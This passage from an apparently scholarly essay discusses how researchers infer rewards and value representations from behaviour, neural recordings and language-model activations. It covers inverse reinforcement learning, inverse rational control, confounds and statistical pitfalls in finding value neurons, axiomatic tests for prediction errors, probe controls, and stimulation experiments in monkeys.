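The practical loss could be large. Suppose a machine has to choose a juice for the monkey, and rewards range from −1 to 1. If it always chooses grape, and the monkey's reward is −1 for grape and 1 for apple, the monkey loses 2, the most it could lose. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that in general no policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because for every policy there is some reward function under which the expected loss is at least half the maximum.

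Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring rewards requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that can't come from observation. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. For instance, someone watching the chess games might assume that a player who sets clever traps for himself is trying to lose.

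### What opening the system adds

In 2020, Armstrong distinguished three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is a complete map from inputs to outputs. White-box knowledge is the algorithm that produces them. Structured white-box knowledge also includes labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Many algorithms produce the same outputs, and there are many ways to label the same algorithm.

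Simplicity helps with the first gap, since the shortest algorithm that fits is usually a sensible guess. Armstrong thinks it doesn't help with the second. A researcher who wants three connected modules called beliefs, preferences and action selection can swap the first two labels. She can also let beliefs and preferences only pass signals along and call everything else action selection, as with the monkey's reflex. This second labelling is simpler than a sensible one because she doesn't need to specify where the modules begin and end.

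One objection is that a good description of an agent will usually separate out its goals anyway. When ice hockey teams swap ends after the first period, a list of every player's habits would need rewriting, while a description that includes "get the puck into the opponents' net" needs only the location of that net changed. This is a good reason to expect a compact algorithm to contain something like a goal, and a researcher with white-box access might find it. But it doesn't show that this part should be called a goal, because someone could still insist that it belongs to the planner and that the team wants nothing.

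The researcher needs a rule for labelling components. A natural one is to call a component a preference if changing it makes the system pursue a different outcome as skilfully as before. By that rule, damage to a chess player's memory doesn't change his preferences, but a change that makes him try to lose as skilfully as he tried to win does. Armstrong suggests other rules, such as that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs as new information arrives.

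Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour alone have to assume how rational the agent is. Access to the agent's internals replaces that assumption with one about what counts as a preference. I think the second assumption is far easier to accept, because people who disagree about how rational someone is can often agree on what it would mean for him to want something else.

Even internal evidence cannot settle the case of the perverse monkey. Suppose a circuit computes a number for each juice and the monkey takes the juice with the lowest number. One researcher calls the number a cost, which the monkey avoids, while another calls it a reward, which the monkey perversely minimises. No recording or intervention could separate these descriptions, because they differ only in the sign each researcher gives the number. Most people would choose the first because they assume that agents generally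 go after what they like.

### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

A narrower approach allows the agent only one kind of irrationality. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal acts rationally on its own understanding of the world, which may be mistaken. Their method, inverse rational control, infers that understanding along with the animal's rewards. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Pitkow describes giving the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each behaving optimally for a different world, and finding which one behaves most like the animal.

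The 2018 test used a simulated animal that foraged at two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared inside them at random, and a coloured light on each box gave an unreliable clue to whether it held any. The animal's reward was 1 for food, −0.3 for opening a box, −0.2 for each step of travel and 0.2 for resting between the boxes. The simulation also gave the animal mistaken beliefs. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the animal believed these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. The method recovered the animal's beliefs and rewards from its actions and what it saw.

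Mistaken beliefs and unusual rewards can look alike. Suppose an animal empties the first box, gets no useful clue from the light and opens the box again as soon as the probability of food exceeds the cost of opening it. (This ignores what happens afterwards.) The probability b then changes at each step according to

b_next = 0.15 + 0.8b with accurate beliefs

b_next = 0.2 + 0.7b with the mistaken ones

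Over three steps, the probability rises from 0.15 to 0.27 to 0.37 with accurate beliefs, and from 0.20 to 0.34 to 0.44 with mistaken ones. An animal with accurate beliefs and a cost of 0.3 for opening the box opens it on the third step, and so does an animal with mistaken beliefs and a cost of 0.4. A recording of the animal's beliefs would show which case applies, and therefore how much the animal minds opening boxes.

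*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), by Wu, Minhae Kwon, Saurabh Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, adds such a recording. The researchers first infer the animal's beliefs from its behaviour, then look for neural activity that represents them and check whether it changes from one moment to the next as the inferred beliefs should. If it does, researchers can be confident that they are capturing part of the brain's computation, Pitkow says in Rice University's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*.

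This test is more demanding than a correlation. A cell that counted the time since the animal last ate would correlate with the animal's belief that food is back, because both rise together. But under the mistaken rates, a belief of 0.2 should rise to 0.34 at the next step, while a belief of 0.9, perhaps after a very red light, should fall to 0.83. The cell's count would rise in both cases. The test also doesn't require the researcher to know how many spikes stand for a given probability, because the belief covers 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its long-run level at every step, whatever scale the cells use.

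The 2020 work tested this on simulated agents, and the method recovered their beliefs and rewards, and how their simulated neurons updated those beliefs. Pitkow has described training an artificial neural network on a more general version of the foraging task, inferring the network's beliefs from its behaviour and finding them in its activity. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to tasks with continuous movement.

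These demonstrations are encouraging, but the method's main assumption is that animals act rationally on their beliefs, even mistaken ones. The simulated animals were built to do this, and a real monkey may not. The test also checks beliefs directly but rewards only indirectly. Inverse rational control avoids the ambiguity from shaping by assuming a short list of possible rewards and costs. If the monkey liked the coloured lights for their own sake, that reward would not be on the list.

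*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (Chalk, Tkacik and Marre, 2021) applies inverse reinforcement learning to neurons rather than to behaviour. The method treats each neuron as an agent whose only action is to fire or stay silent, and infers a reward function over the states of the whole network. It assumes that neurons are penalised for making their firing depend on their inputs, which generally makes the inferred reward function unique.

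They tested it on a simulated network of eight neurons optimised to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for another. The method recovered this rule from the network's activity. It also predicted how the neurons would respond after one of them died or the inputs changed, if the network readjusted to do the same job.

The cost assumption selects one reward function from many, but it doesn't show that the network has a reward function. For a network without inputs, the inferred reward of a state depends on how much more likely each neuron's activity is, given the other neurons' activity, than it is on average. If two neurons usually fire together, the inferred reward would therefore favour their firing together, even if they did so only because the same wire drove both. Chalk and colleagues propose testing the inferred reward on new conditions, as the simulation did. Cutting the wire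 would be one such condition, and the neurons would probably not readjust to keep firing together.

### Recovering rewards that researchers chose

Nobody knows a monkey's true reward function, but developers know which reward they used to train a language model. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used this to check inverse reinforcement learning in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained two small language models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, with a reward for non-toxic text, then tried to recover that reward by comparing non-toxic outputs from after the training with toxic ones from before it.

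The recovered reward models classified comments as toxic or not with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, slightly better than the reward used to train the models. The higher accuracy is odd for a reconstruction, since a faithful copy should reproduce the original's mistakes.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used a recovered reward to train the original models again. On a set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the smaller model's probability of toxic output was 12.4 per cent before this training, 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. The larger model's figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent, so training on the true reward had little effect for the recovered reward to reproduce.

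Joselowitz and colleagues kept 60 reward models from 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these did similarly well at classification, with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.80, but they assigned different rewards to the same text. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this non-uniqueness as a strength because it offers a range of plausible interpretations, but it is a weakness for someone trying to learn what one particular model was trained to do.

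The size of a reward matters even when the ranking is the same. Suppose one reward model gives a polite answer 1, a rude one 0 and a vile one −1, and another gives them 1, 0.9 and −10. Both rank the answers identically, but the first gives always being rude the same average reward as being polite or vile with equal probability, so training on it would favour neither. Training on the second would strongly favour always being rude over that mix.

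In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They require the inferred reward to separate these pairs, which they call failures, by a wider margin, and they prove that this leaves fewer reward functions that fit.

They used a distance called STARC to measure how close each recovered reward came to the true one. Their version subtracts the average from each set of scores, rescales both sets to the same overall size and adds up the differences between them. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 are at distance 0 from scores of 10, 20 and 30, but at distance 0.33 from scores of 0, 1 and 5, even though all three sets put the answers in the same order. Two unrelated sets of scores that follow bell curves would be about 1.4 apart.

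| Method, on Pythia 410M | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (maximum entropy) | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Focus on failures found from true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Focus on failures found from the method's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, the best classifier was further from the true reward than the standard method was, although they write that it had the lowest distance. The version that came closer than the standard method needed toxicity labels, which a researcher auditing an unfamiliar model for unknown goals would not have.

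One possible explanation is that the trained model's output was always labelled as the preferred one in each pair, though it must sometimes have been the more toxic of the two. An accurate reward function would rank such a pair opposite to its label, so the method would treat that ranking as a failure and push the reward towards the wrong answer. Narrowing the set of candidate rewards doesn't help if the extra requirements exclude the true one.

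Training a new model on a reward recovered with the failure-focused method reduced its toxicity to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the standard method and 4 per cent for the true reward. The recovered reward is therefore useful for reducing toxicity, but this doesn't show that the original model learned from the same reward.

Neither team used the trained policy's own activations to decide between candidate rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues built their reward models on activations from the model before its toxicity training, and Patel and colleagues used a separate text encoder. Their results therefore show roughly how well behaviour alone can recover the reward in small models trained for a single, simple goal. Adding the trained policy's activations to the same set-up would show whether they bring the recovered reward closer to the true one. Nobody can make that comparison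 with a monkey, because its true reward is unknown.

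## Whether a decoded signal stands for value or for something that accompanies it

A signal inside a system can match the values inferred from the system's behaviour without representing value, because many other things rise and fall with value. When a monkey expects a lot of juice, it pays closer attention, its pupils widen and it moves faster, so a recording of any of these would match the juice's value fairly well. Hayden and Niv think most experiments have this problem, because a value inferred from choices is only a summary of those choices. Anything that influences choice will correlate with it.

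### What accompanies value

In 2004 the neuroscientist John Maunsell pointed out that experiments on attention and experiments on reward often change the same thing. Researchers usually get an animal to attend to part of a screen by rewarding it, so a stronger brain response to that part could reflect either the attention or the reward. John O'Doherty's 2014 review *The problem with value* adds bodily reactions to the possible explanations, such as changes in heart rate and the tensing of muscles before a movement. Researchers can measure some of these and subtract their effect, but attention can shift without any visible sign.

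Arousal is easier to separate from value. If failing a trial leads to a long wait, a monkey will probably try harder even though the trial has become less attractive. A cell that signals arousal should then fire more, while a cell that signals value should fire less.

It is harder to rule out that a cell responds to the identity of a reward and not its value. Suppose a cell fires at a different rate for each of three juices, for reasons unrelated to value. The three rates can fall in six orders, two of which rise or fall steadily with value, so one such cell in three will look like a value cell by chance. With five rewards, only one in 60 will.

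Lopatina, McDannald and colleagues (2015), in *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues*, examined this question in 18 rats. The rats first learned that an odour predicted a medium drop of flavoured milk. The researchers then followed that odour with one of three new ones, which predicted a larger drop, a smaller drop or no change. Sixty cells in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to the odour for the larger drop. Only five of them responded to the three new odours in order of value, no more than chance would produce. Another 19 responded only to the odour for the larger drop, and 16 responded to the odours for both the larger and the smaller drop. Most of these cells seem to have signalled something specific about the coming drop, such as that it would be larger, at least early in learning.

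Attention proved less of a concern in one careful test. In *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022) showed two monkeys pairs of pictures that stood for different amounts of juice. A cue told the monkey which picture was likely to change brightness, and the monkey earned juice by reporting the change. A computer picked one of the two pictures at random to set the amount, so the monkey gained nothing by attending to the more valuable one. One monkey caught 94.2 per cent of changes at the cued picture and 90.3 per cent at the other, and recordings from another brain region confirmed that attention had followed the cue. Of 349 orbitofrontal cells, 126 responded to value, and their activity mostly reflected the more valuable picture, whichever one the monkey was attending to.

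An earlier experiment from the same laboratory suggested that attention does affect value signals. Xie, Nie and Yang (2018), in *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex*, briefly rotated one of two cues to attract a monkey's attention. Among 73 cells that fired more for larger rewards, 28 responded more strongly when the more valuable cue rotated than when the less valuable one did. Among 37 cells that fired more for smaller rewards, 12 responded more strongly when the less valuable cue rotated. The average effect was small. Perhaps sudden movement shifts these signals but deliberate attention does not.

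In both experiments, the cells did not track how much juice the monkey should have expected. If one cue stands for 8 drops and the other for none, and a computer picks between them at random, the average is 4 drops, but the cells responded roughly as they did to the 8-drop cue alone. Their activity is more accurately described as the value of the better cue in view than simply as value.

A language model has no pupil or heart-rate responses, but its preferences are also accompanied by other things. The tasks it tends to choose may also be ones that it does well, that people often request, or that are worded cheerfully. Its activations probably carry information about all of these.

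### Value neurons in unrelated recordings

Ordinary statistical analysis can produce an apparent value signal even in recordings unrelated to the task. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) examined claims that cells in the striatum represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Studies had often reported that such cells made up between 10 and 40 per cent of those recorded.

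Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first simulated a learner that chose repeatedly between two actions. In each of four blocks of trials, one action had a 10 or 90 per cent chance of reward and the other had a 50 per cent chance. After each trial, the learner updated its estimate of the chosen action's value, with a learning rate of 0.1. They fitted a learning model to the choices, as an experimenter would, and used it to compute both action values on every trial. They applied the standard test, which counts a cell as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values.

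| Cells tested | Share classed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated cells that do track an action value | 42% |
| Simulated cells whose firing drifts at random | 42% |
| 89 cells from a monkey's motor cortex, in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| 39 cells from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |

The test should have flagged slightly under 10 per cent of the unrelated cells, because it checks two values and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. It flagged more than twice that share in unconscious rats, which had no choices to make.

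The excess arises because firing rates and action values both change slowly. A cell's firing rate often drifts over a session, perhaps because the animal gets tired or full. Action values change slowly because the animal learns them gradually and the odds stay fixed for a whole block. Two slowly changing series often correlate by chance, but the standard test treats every trial as independent. Suppose a cell's firing correlates with an action value at 0.3 over 174 trials. The *t* statistic, the usual measure of significance, is then 4.1, well above the threshold of about 2. But if drift makes neighbouring trials so alike that the session contains only about ten independent observations, the correct *t* is 0.9, well below the threshold.

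Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the share of false alarms. In theory, adding trials should increase that share for randomly drifting cells, because it lowers the correlation needed to pass the test. Two earlier groups had tried to correct for the problem, but many unrelated cells still passed their corrected tests.

The proposed remedy is to compare each cell's activity with the action values from other sessions as well as its own. A real action-value neuron should match its own session better than a session from another day. When this check was applied to published recordings from rats' basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. The check misses more genuine cells than the standard test does. It found 29 per cent of simulated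 action-value neurons, while the standard test found 42 per cent.

They also showed that a cell can be involved in the choice without representing value. They simulated a learner that keeps no action values and adjusts only its tendency to choose one action over the other, much like Hayden and Niv's actor. When they simulated cells that tracked this tendency, the standard test classed 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons. The firing of such a cell should rise with the value of one action and fall with the value of the other. But because firing is noisy, often only one of the two correlations reaches significance, and the cell then appears to track the value of a single action.

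A researcher can separate the two kinds of cell by looking at the sum and the difference of the action values. A cell that tracks the value of the left-hand action should correlate with both, while one that tracks the tendency to go left should correlate only with the difference. This works if the two values vary equally, the odds of reward change at random from trial to trial and the animal has finished learning. In simulations that met these conditions, the method identified 32 per cent of action-value neurons. It also wrongly picked out 5 per cent of cells that tracked the tendency to choose and 0.2 per cent of randomly drifting cells.

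Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. The stricter tests reduced the number of neurons classed as action-value neurons, but it stayed above chance in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. They also argue that comparing sessions can be too strict, because if every session uses similar blocks, the values from another day resemble the real ones and genuine action-value neurons fail the test. In the monkeys' task, values changed at random between trials, so drift could not explain the signals there.

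The results address the objection about drift better than the objection about choice. Depending on the brain area, 13 to 43 per cent of the rats' action-value neurons also tracked the difference between the two values. Signals related to action value therefore probably exist, but they are rarer than the standard test suggested and are mixed with signals about which action the animal is likely to take.

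Drift is less of a problem in a network, because researchers can give it thousands of separate prompts and nothing carries over from one to the next. It can still be a problem within a single long text. As an AI agent nears the end of a task, the value of its situation tends to rise, but so do other things that build up, such as the word count. A probe that tracked only the length of the text could therefore appear to track value. Researchers could detect this by checking the probe's scores against the values from other tasks of similar length.

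### A match that barely depends on the model

As the earlier monkey example showed, brain activity that matches a model with one learning rate may match one with a different rate nearly as well. Wilson and Niv (2015) asked in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* how much a wrong learning rate would weaken the match in brain imaging.

The answer depends on how strongly the series from the wrong model correlates with the series from the right one. If rewards vary around a fixed average and there are many trials, the correlation between the prediction errors of two learners with learning rates a and b is

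ρ = (a + b) √((2 − a)(2 − b)) / (2(a + b − ab))

For learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1, this gives a correlation of 0.92. The lowest possible correlation, with one rate close to 0 and the other close to 1, is about 0.7. In a typical scan, a region that carried a prediction error would still show a significant match with a model whose learning rate was as wrong as possible.

A learner with a learning rate of 0 never updates its expectations, so its "prediction error" is just the reward. In experiments of this kind, a signal that tracked only reward would therefore correlate at about 0.7 or more with any prediction error a researcher might compute. An ordinary regression can't reliably distinguish a reward signal from a prediction error signal.

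Wilson and Niv checked these predictions on data from two earlier studies with 16 people each. In one, people chose between options with fixed payouts, and the researchers looked at the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. For most people, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was negligible by statistical standards.

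In the other study, where the payouts drifted over 300 choices, the fit was much more sensitive to the learning rate, and the best average estimate was 0.36. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex matched prediction errors when the researchers assumed a low learning rate and matched values when they assumed a higher one. An analyst who assumed the wrong rate could therefore have misidentified what the region was doing.

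This robustness helps researchers locate learning signals in the brain but makes it harder to tell which model is correct. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* argues that the parameters do matter in psychiatry, where researchers often compare patients' signals with those of healthy people.

The same problem arises with language models. In the earlier example of a polite, a rude and a vile answer, two reward models ranked the answers identically but would train different policies. Their scores correlate at 0.87, so a probe whose output tracked one set of scores would track the other fairly well. To find out which reward function a network represents, researchers should therefore compare the candidates on cases where they differ most.

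### Three rules for a prediction error

In *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, the economists Caplin and Dean (2008) proposed a test that needs no learning model. It consists of three rules, which they call axioms, that any signal encoding a prediction error must satisfy, whatever the animal's learning rate and however the signal scales with the error. The researcher uses lotteries with known odds, records the response to each prize from each lottery, and checks the responses against the axioms.

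- If one prize produces a bigger response than another at some odds, it must do so at all odds.
- If a prize produces a bigger response in one lottery than in another, every other prize the two lotteries share must do so too.
- Any prize that the subject fully expected must produce the same response as any other fully expected prize.

A lottery that pays £5 or nothing illustrates the rules. With a 25 per cent chance of winning, the expected payout is £1.25, so a win gives a prediction error of £3.75. The table compares this prediction error with a signal that tracks the size of the surprise, whether good or bad, and one that tracks the money received.

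| Chance of winning | Outcome | Prediction error | Size of surprise | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Win £5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 25% | Nothing | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 75% | Win £5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 75% | Nothing | −3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 100% | Win £5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0% | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction error satisfies all three rules. The surprise signal breaks the rule about prizes, because a win produces a bigger response than no win when winning is unlikely and a smaller one when winning is likely. The money signal breaks the rule about fully expected prizes, because a certain £5 produces a response of 5 and a certain £0 produces a response of 0. The test therefore distinguishes reward from prediction error, which Wilson and Niv showed a regression often can't do.

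Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, explains that with two possible prizes, a signal that breaks any of the three rules can't be a prediction error, while one that obeys all three behaves like the prediction error for some reward function. Researchers would still need to check that function against the subject's choices. The rules also can't distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it, since shaping leaves the prediction error unchanged.

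Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, ran the test on people in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the rules, but activity in the anterior insula did not. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that no prediction-error model can explain the insula's activity, which may instead reflect how salient an outcome is. A regression might easily have missed this, because salience and prediction error can correlate.

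Other researchers have since tested other signals against the rules. A commentary, *Neuroeconomics* (2014), describes a study in which dopamine itself satisfied them. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* identifies a magnetic signal from the brain that peaks 320 milliseconds after an outcome and obeys the rules reasonably well. The rule about fully expected prizes is a weak point in any such study, because a signal passes it when researchers find no difference between two responses, and a noisy recording makes a real difference easy to miss.

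Researchers can test for value in a similar way. If a monkey prefers a large drink to a medium one and a medium one to a small one, the continuity axiom of economic theory implies that the monkey will value some gamble between the large and small drinks as much as the medium one. A cell that signals value should respond equally to that gamble and the medium drink. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* reports that neurons in the amygdala pass a test based on this axiom.

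### Two small rewards and one large one

Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether a signal behaves like a number on a scale. They discuss an experiment in which a computer program learned to tell from orbitofrontal activity whether a picture stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. The program did better than chance, but it could have done so even if the cells gave each reward an arbitrary label. Unlike such labels, values should add up, so seeing two pictures together that each promise 0.1 ml should produce about the same activity as seeing one picture that promises 0.2 ml.

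The combination has to be new to the monkey. Otherwise, the monkey could have learned to treat the pair as a single picture with its own label. Hayden and Niv would also like the response to stay the same when an experimenter changes the monkey's preference without changing the juice, for example by showing the monkey one picture more often. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had run the test.

Recordings from the experiment with rotating cues suggest that orbitofrontal cells might fail this test, since they responded to a pair of cues much as they did to the better one alone. But the monkeys received only one of the two rewards, and a fair test would have to deliver both. Even then, a failure might mean only that the cells signal the value of one offer at a time.

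Passing the test would not be conclusive either, because the volume of juice adds up just as value does. Using two juices would help separate volume from value. For the monkey that trades one drop of grape for three of apple, one drop of grape plus three of apple should be worth about as much as two drops of grape or six of apple. The volumes are four, two and six drops, so a cell that tracked volume would respond differently to each. This assumes the exchange rate stays the same when the monkey gets both juices at once.

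### Controls for probes

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a way to catch false matches when probing neural networks. For example, to test a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category from a network's activations, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones is probably memorising words, so its success shows little about what the network represents.

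The same method would work for preferences. A researcher could give each topic a random utility, such as 2 for cheese and −1 for mathematics, and train a probe to predict it from differently worded tasks on those topics. Success would show that a probe can learn which utility goes with each topic without the network valuing anything, just as a cell that signals a juice's identity can look like a value cell. Gilg and colleagues tested on topics that were not in the probe's training data, which gives some protection against this problem.

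Probes need to be tested on new examples because they are flexible. Gilg and colleagues' Gemma probe had more weights than training tasks, so with unconstrained weights it could generally have fitted any set of labels exactly, including random ones.

Another useful comparison is an untrained network with the same structure as the real one but random weights, so it has no preferences. Its activations still depend on the words in the prompt, and a probe may find enough information in them to predict preferences. If the probe does about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its accuracy reflects the words and the probe itself. The text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used is a tougher comparison because it represents what the words mean.

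Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used unrelated recordings for the same purpose. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently active spots in its brain. They had deliberately not corrected for testing many locations at once. At a threshold of one false alarm in 1,000, a scan with 100,000 locations should produce about 100 false alarms. A researcher who uses the same threshold to search 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features for one that tracks value should expect about 16 false alarms.

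In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein similarly argue that, in neuroscience, showing that a cell is related to a task doesn't show that it represents value, because many other hypotheses also predict a relationship.

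The choice of labels matters as much as the statistics. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, such as curiosity and discipline, on six open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training texts and scored each token's relevance to the value from 0 to 6. The probes scored texts about their own value higher than texts about other values, so they do more than detect that a text is about values. But the labels record whether a passage is about curiosity, and a model can recognise curiosity without caring about it. The probes are better evidence on the paper's main question, which is whether models understand such concepts.

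Its tests also show that a sample can easily look larger than it is. One test used about 4,000 tokens, but they came from only 80 short descriptions, and tokens from the same description are far from independent. The researchers had also used those descriptions to pick the best layer for each probe, which tends to inflate the result. The probes still separated the values in the other tests, which used new texts about concrete events and decisions.

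Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, asked models to compare pairs of texts, such as two chatbot answers, and trained probes on the activations to predict which text people preferred. The probes agreed with people more often than the models' own answers did. This makes the probes useful as automatic judges, but it also means that the activations carried information about quality that the models did not fully use when they answered. A probe that matches people's preferences may therefore reveal little about the model's own. Mazeika and colleagues and Gilg and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from the models' choices.

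### Running the stricter tests on a language model

Nobody appears to have published a test of Caplin and Dean's axioms, or of Hayden and Niv's additivity proposal, on a language model's activations. Both tests should be feasible with existing methods.

To test the axioms, a researcher could take two tasks that a model clearly ranks, such as writing a story above sorting a long list. The prompt would give the odds of a lottery between them, then announce which task the model has to do. The researcher would record the activations at the end of that announcement and look for a direction that behaves like a prediction error, using some pairs of tasks to find it and others to test it. Whenever the outcome is uncertain, the story should give a higher reading than the list. Raising the odds of the story should lower the reading for both outcomes. When the outcome is certain in advance, the story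 and the list should give the same reading.

Surprise would be the main rival explanation. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they probably represent how unexpected a word is. A direction that tracked unexpectedness would fail in the same way as the surprise signal in the lottery table. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma should fail for a different reason. If it represents how much Gemma likes a task, it should still be higher for the story when the story is certain. Failing would not count against the vector, since it would represent value rather than prediction error.

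Networks also make the rule about certain outcomes easier to check. A network usually gives the same activations every time it processes the same prompt, so noise can't hide a difference. But two readings will almost never be exactly equal, so the researcher has to decide in advance how close they must be to count as equal. To choose that threshold, she could reword each announcement many times and measure how much the readings vary.

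To test additivity, a researcher could train a probe on the model's preferences among single outcomes, then apply it to combinations that weren't in the training data. Suppose the probe gives 0 for no gift, 1 for a £50 gift and 1.6 for a £100 gift. If it tracks value, it should give about 1.6 for two £50 gifts, not 2, because the recipient ends up with £100 either way. Because she compares the pair with a single gift of the same total, she doesn't need to know how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

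A direction that tracked only the amount of money would also pass this test. To rule that out, she could repeat the test with fines. If the direction tracks value, two £50 fines should give about the same reading as one £100 fine, and both readings should be lower than for a single £50 fine, even though the total is larger. She should also vary the order and length of the descriptions, since a reading taken at the last token might depend mostly on the item mentioned last.

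## Whether the system acts on the signal

A signal can pass every test for representing value and still not influence the choice under study. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found an example in mice. Each mouse chose left or right, and each choice usually led to one of two reward ports, upper or lower, and occasionally to the other. For a stretch of trials one port gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and then the odds reversed. A reward at the upper port therefore meant that the lower port was probably the one with the lower odds.

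After a mouse received a reward at the upper port, its dopamine response on the next trial was higher if it reached the upper port again and lower if it reached the lower one, although nothing new had happened at the lower port. The signal closely resembled a prediction error, and rewards strongly influenced what the mice chose next. But when the researchers activated or inhibited the dopamine cells at the moment of the outcome, later choices did not change.

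Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced these results with a simulated brain. One part worked out which port was currently good by predicting what it would observe, and another learned from prediction errors what to do in each situation. The mice had trained for a long time and had presumably finished the second kind of learning, so an extra error made little difference. In the blocking experiment, by contrast, the rats still had something to learn about the second cue, and stimulating their dopamine cells affected them.

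A researcher can test whether a system uses a signal by changing the signal and leaving the options alone. If the signal drives the choice, the choice should change in a predictable direction and by a predictable amount. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple. If a researcher raises its signal for apple by the value of one drop of apple, the monkey should become indifferent between one drop of grape and two of apple.

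### Stimulating and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tried something close to this. They offered monkeys two juices one after the other and passed a current through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers. The cells that track the two juices lie side by side, so the current should raise the firing of both groups. But if these cells adjust their firing to the range of amounts on offer, the same few extra spikes represent a larger increase in value when the range is wide.

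Suppose the monkey values one drop of grape as much as three drops of apple, and the current adds a tenth of each cell's full range. If grape comes in amounts from 0 to 2 drops and apple from 0 to 10, the current adds 0.2 drops of grape, worth 0.6 drops of apple, and a whole drop of apple, so the monkey should lean towards apple. If apple only goes up to 4 drops, the current adds just 0.4 drops of apple, and the monkey should lean towards grape, a reversal that general excitement would not predict.

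*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that the 2020 experiment produced a bias that depended on the range and changed how much the order of the offers mattered. These effects appeared in different ways at every current from 25 to 125 microamps. At 125 microamps, choices also became more variable if the current came during the second offer, when the monkey had to compare the two. That might mean the comparison happens in the orbitofrontal cortex, but a strong current can also disturb nearby nerve fibres that connect other regions.

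The 2022 experiment therefore used only 5 to 15 microamps. Leaving out the effect of order, Ballesta and colleagues described the choices with

P(apple) = Φ( η × [log(q_apple / q_grape) − log ρ] )

where the q's are the amounts on offer, ρ is the exchange rate and η is how sharply the monkey distinguishes good offers from bad ones. At an exchange rate of 3, a monkey with η at 3 takes four drops of apple over one of grape 81 per cent of the time. If η falls to 2, it does so 72 per cent of the time, but it is still indifferent at three drops.

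In 42 sessions with current during the second offer, η fell and the exchange rate stayed about the same. In 49 sessions with current during the first offer, η did not fall. Noise in the values should have made choices more variable in both cases, so the timing supports the claim that the current disrupted the comparison. The monkeys made no more errors than usual, responded as quickly and did not fall back on habits such as always choosing one side. Most of this evidence consists of tests that found no difference, and only two monkeys took part.

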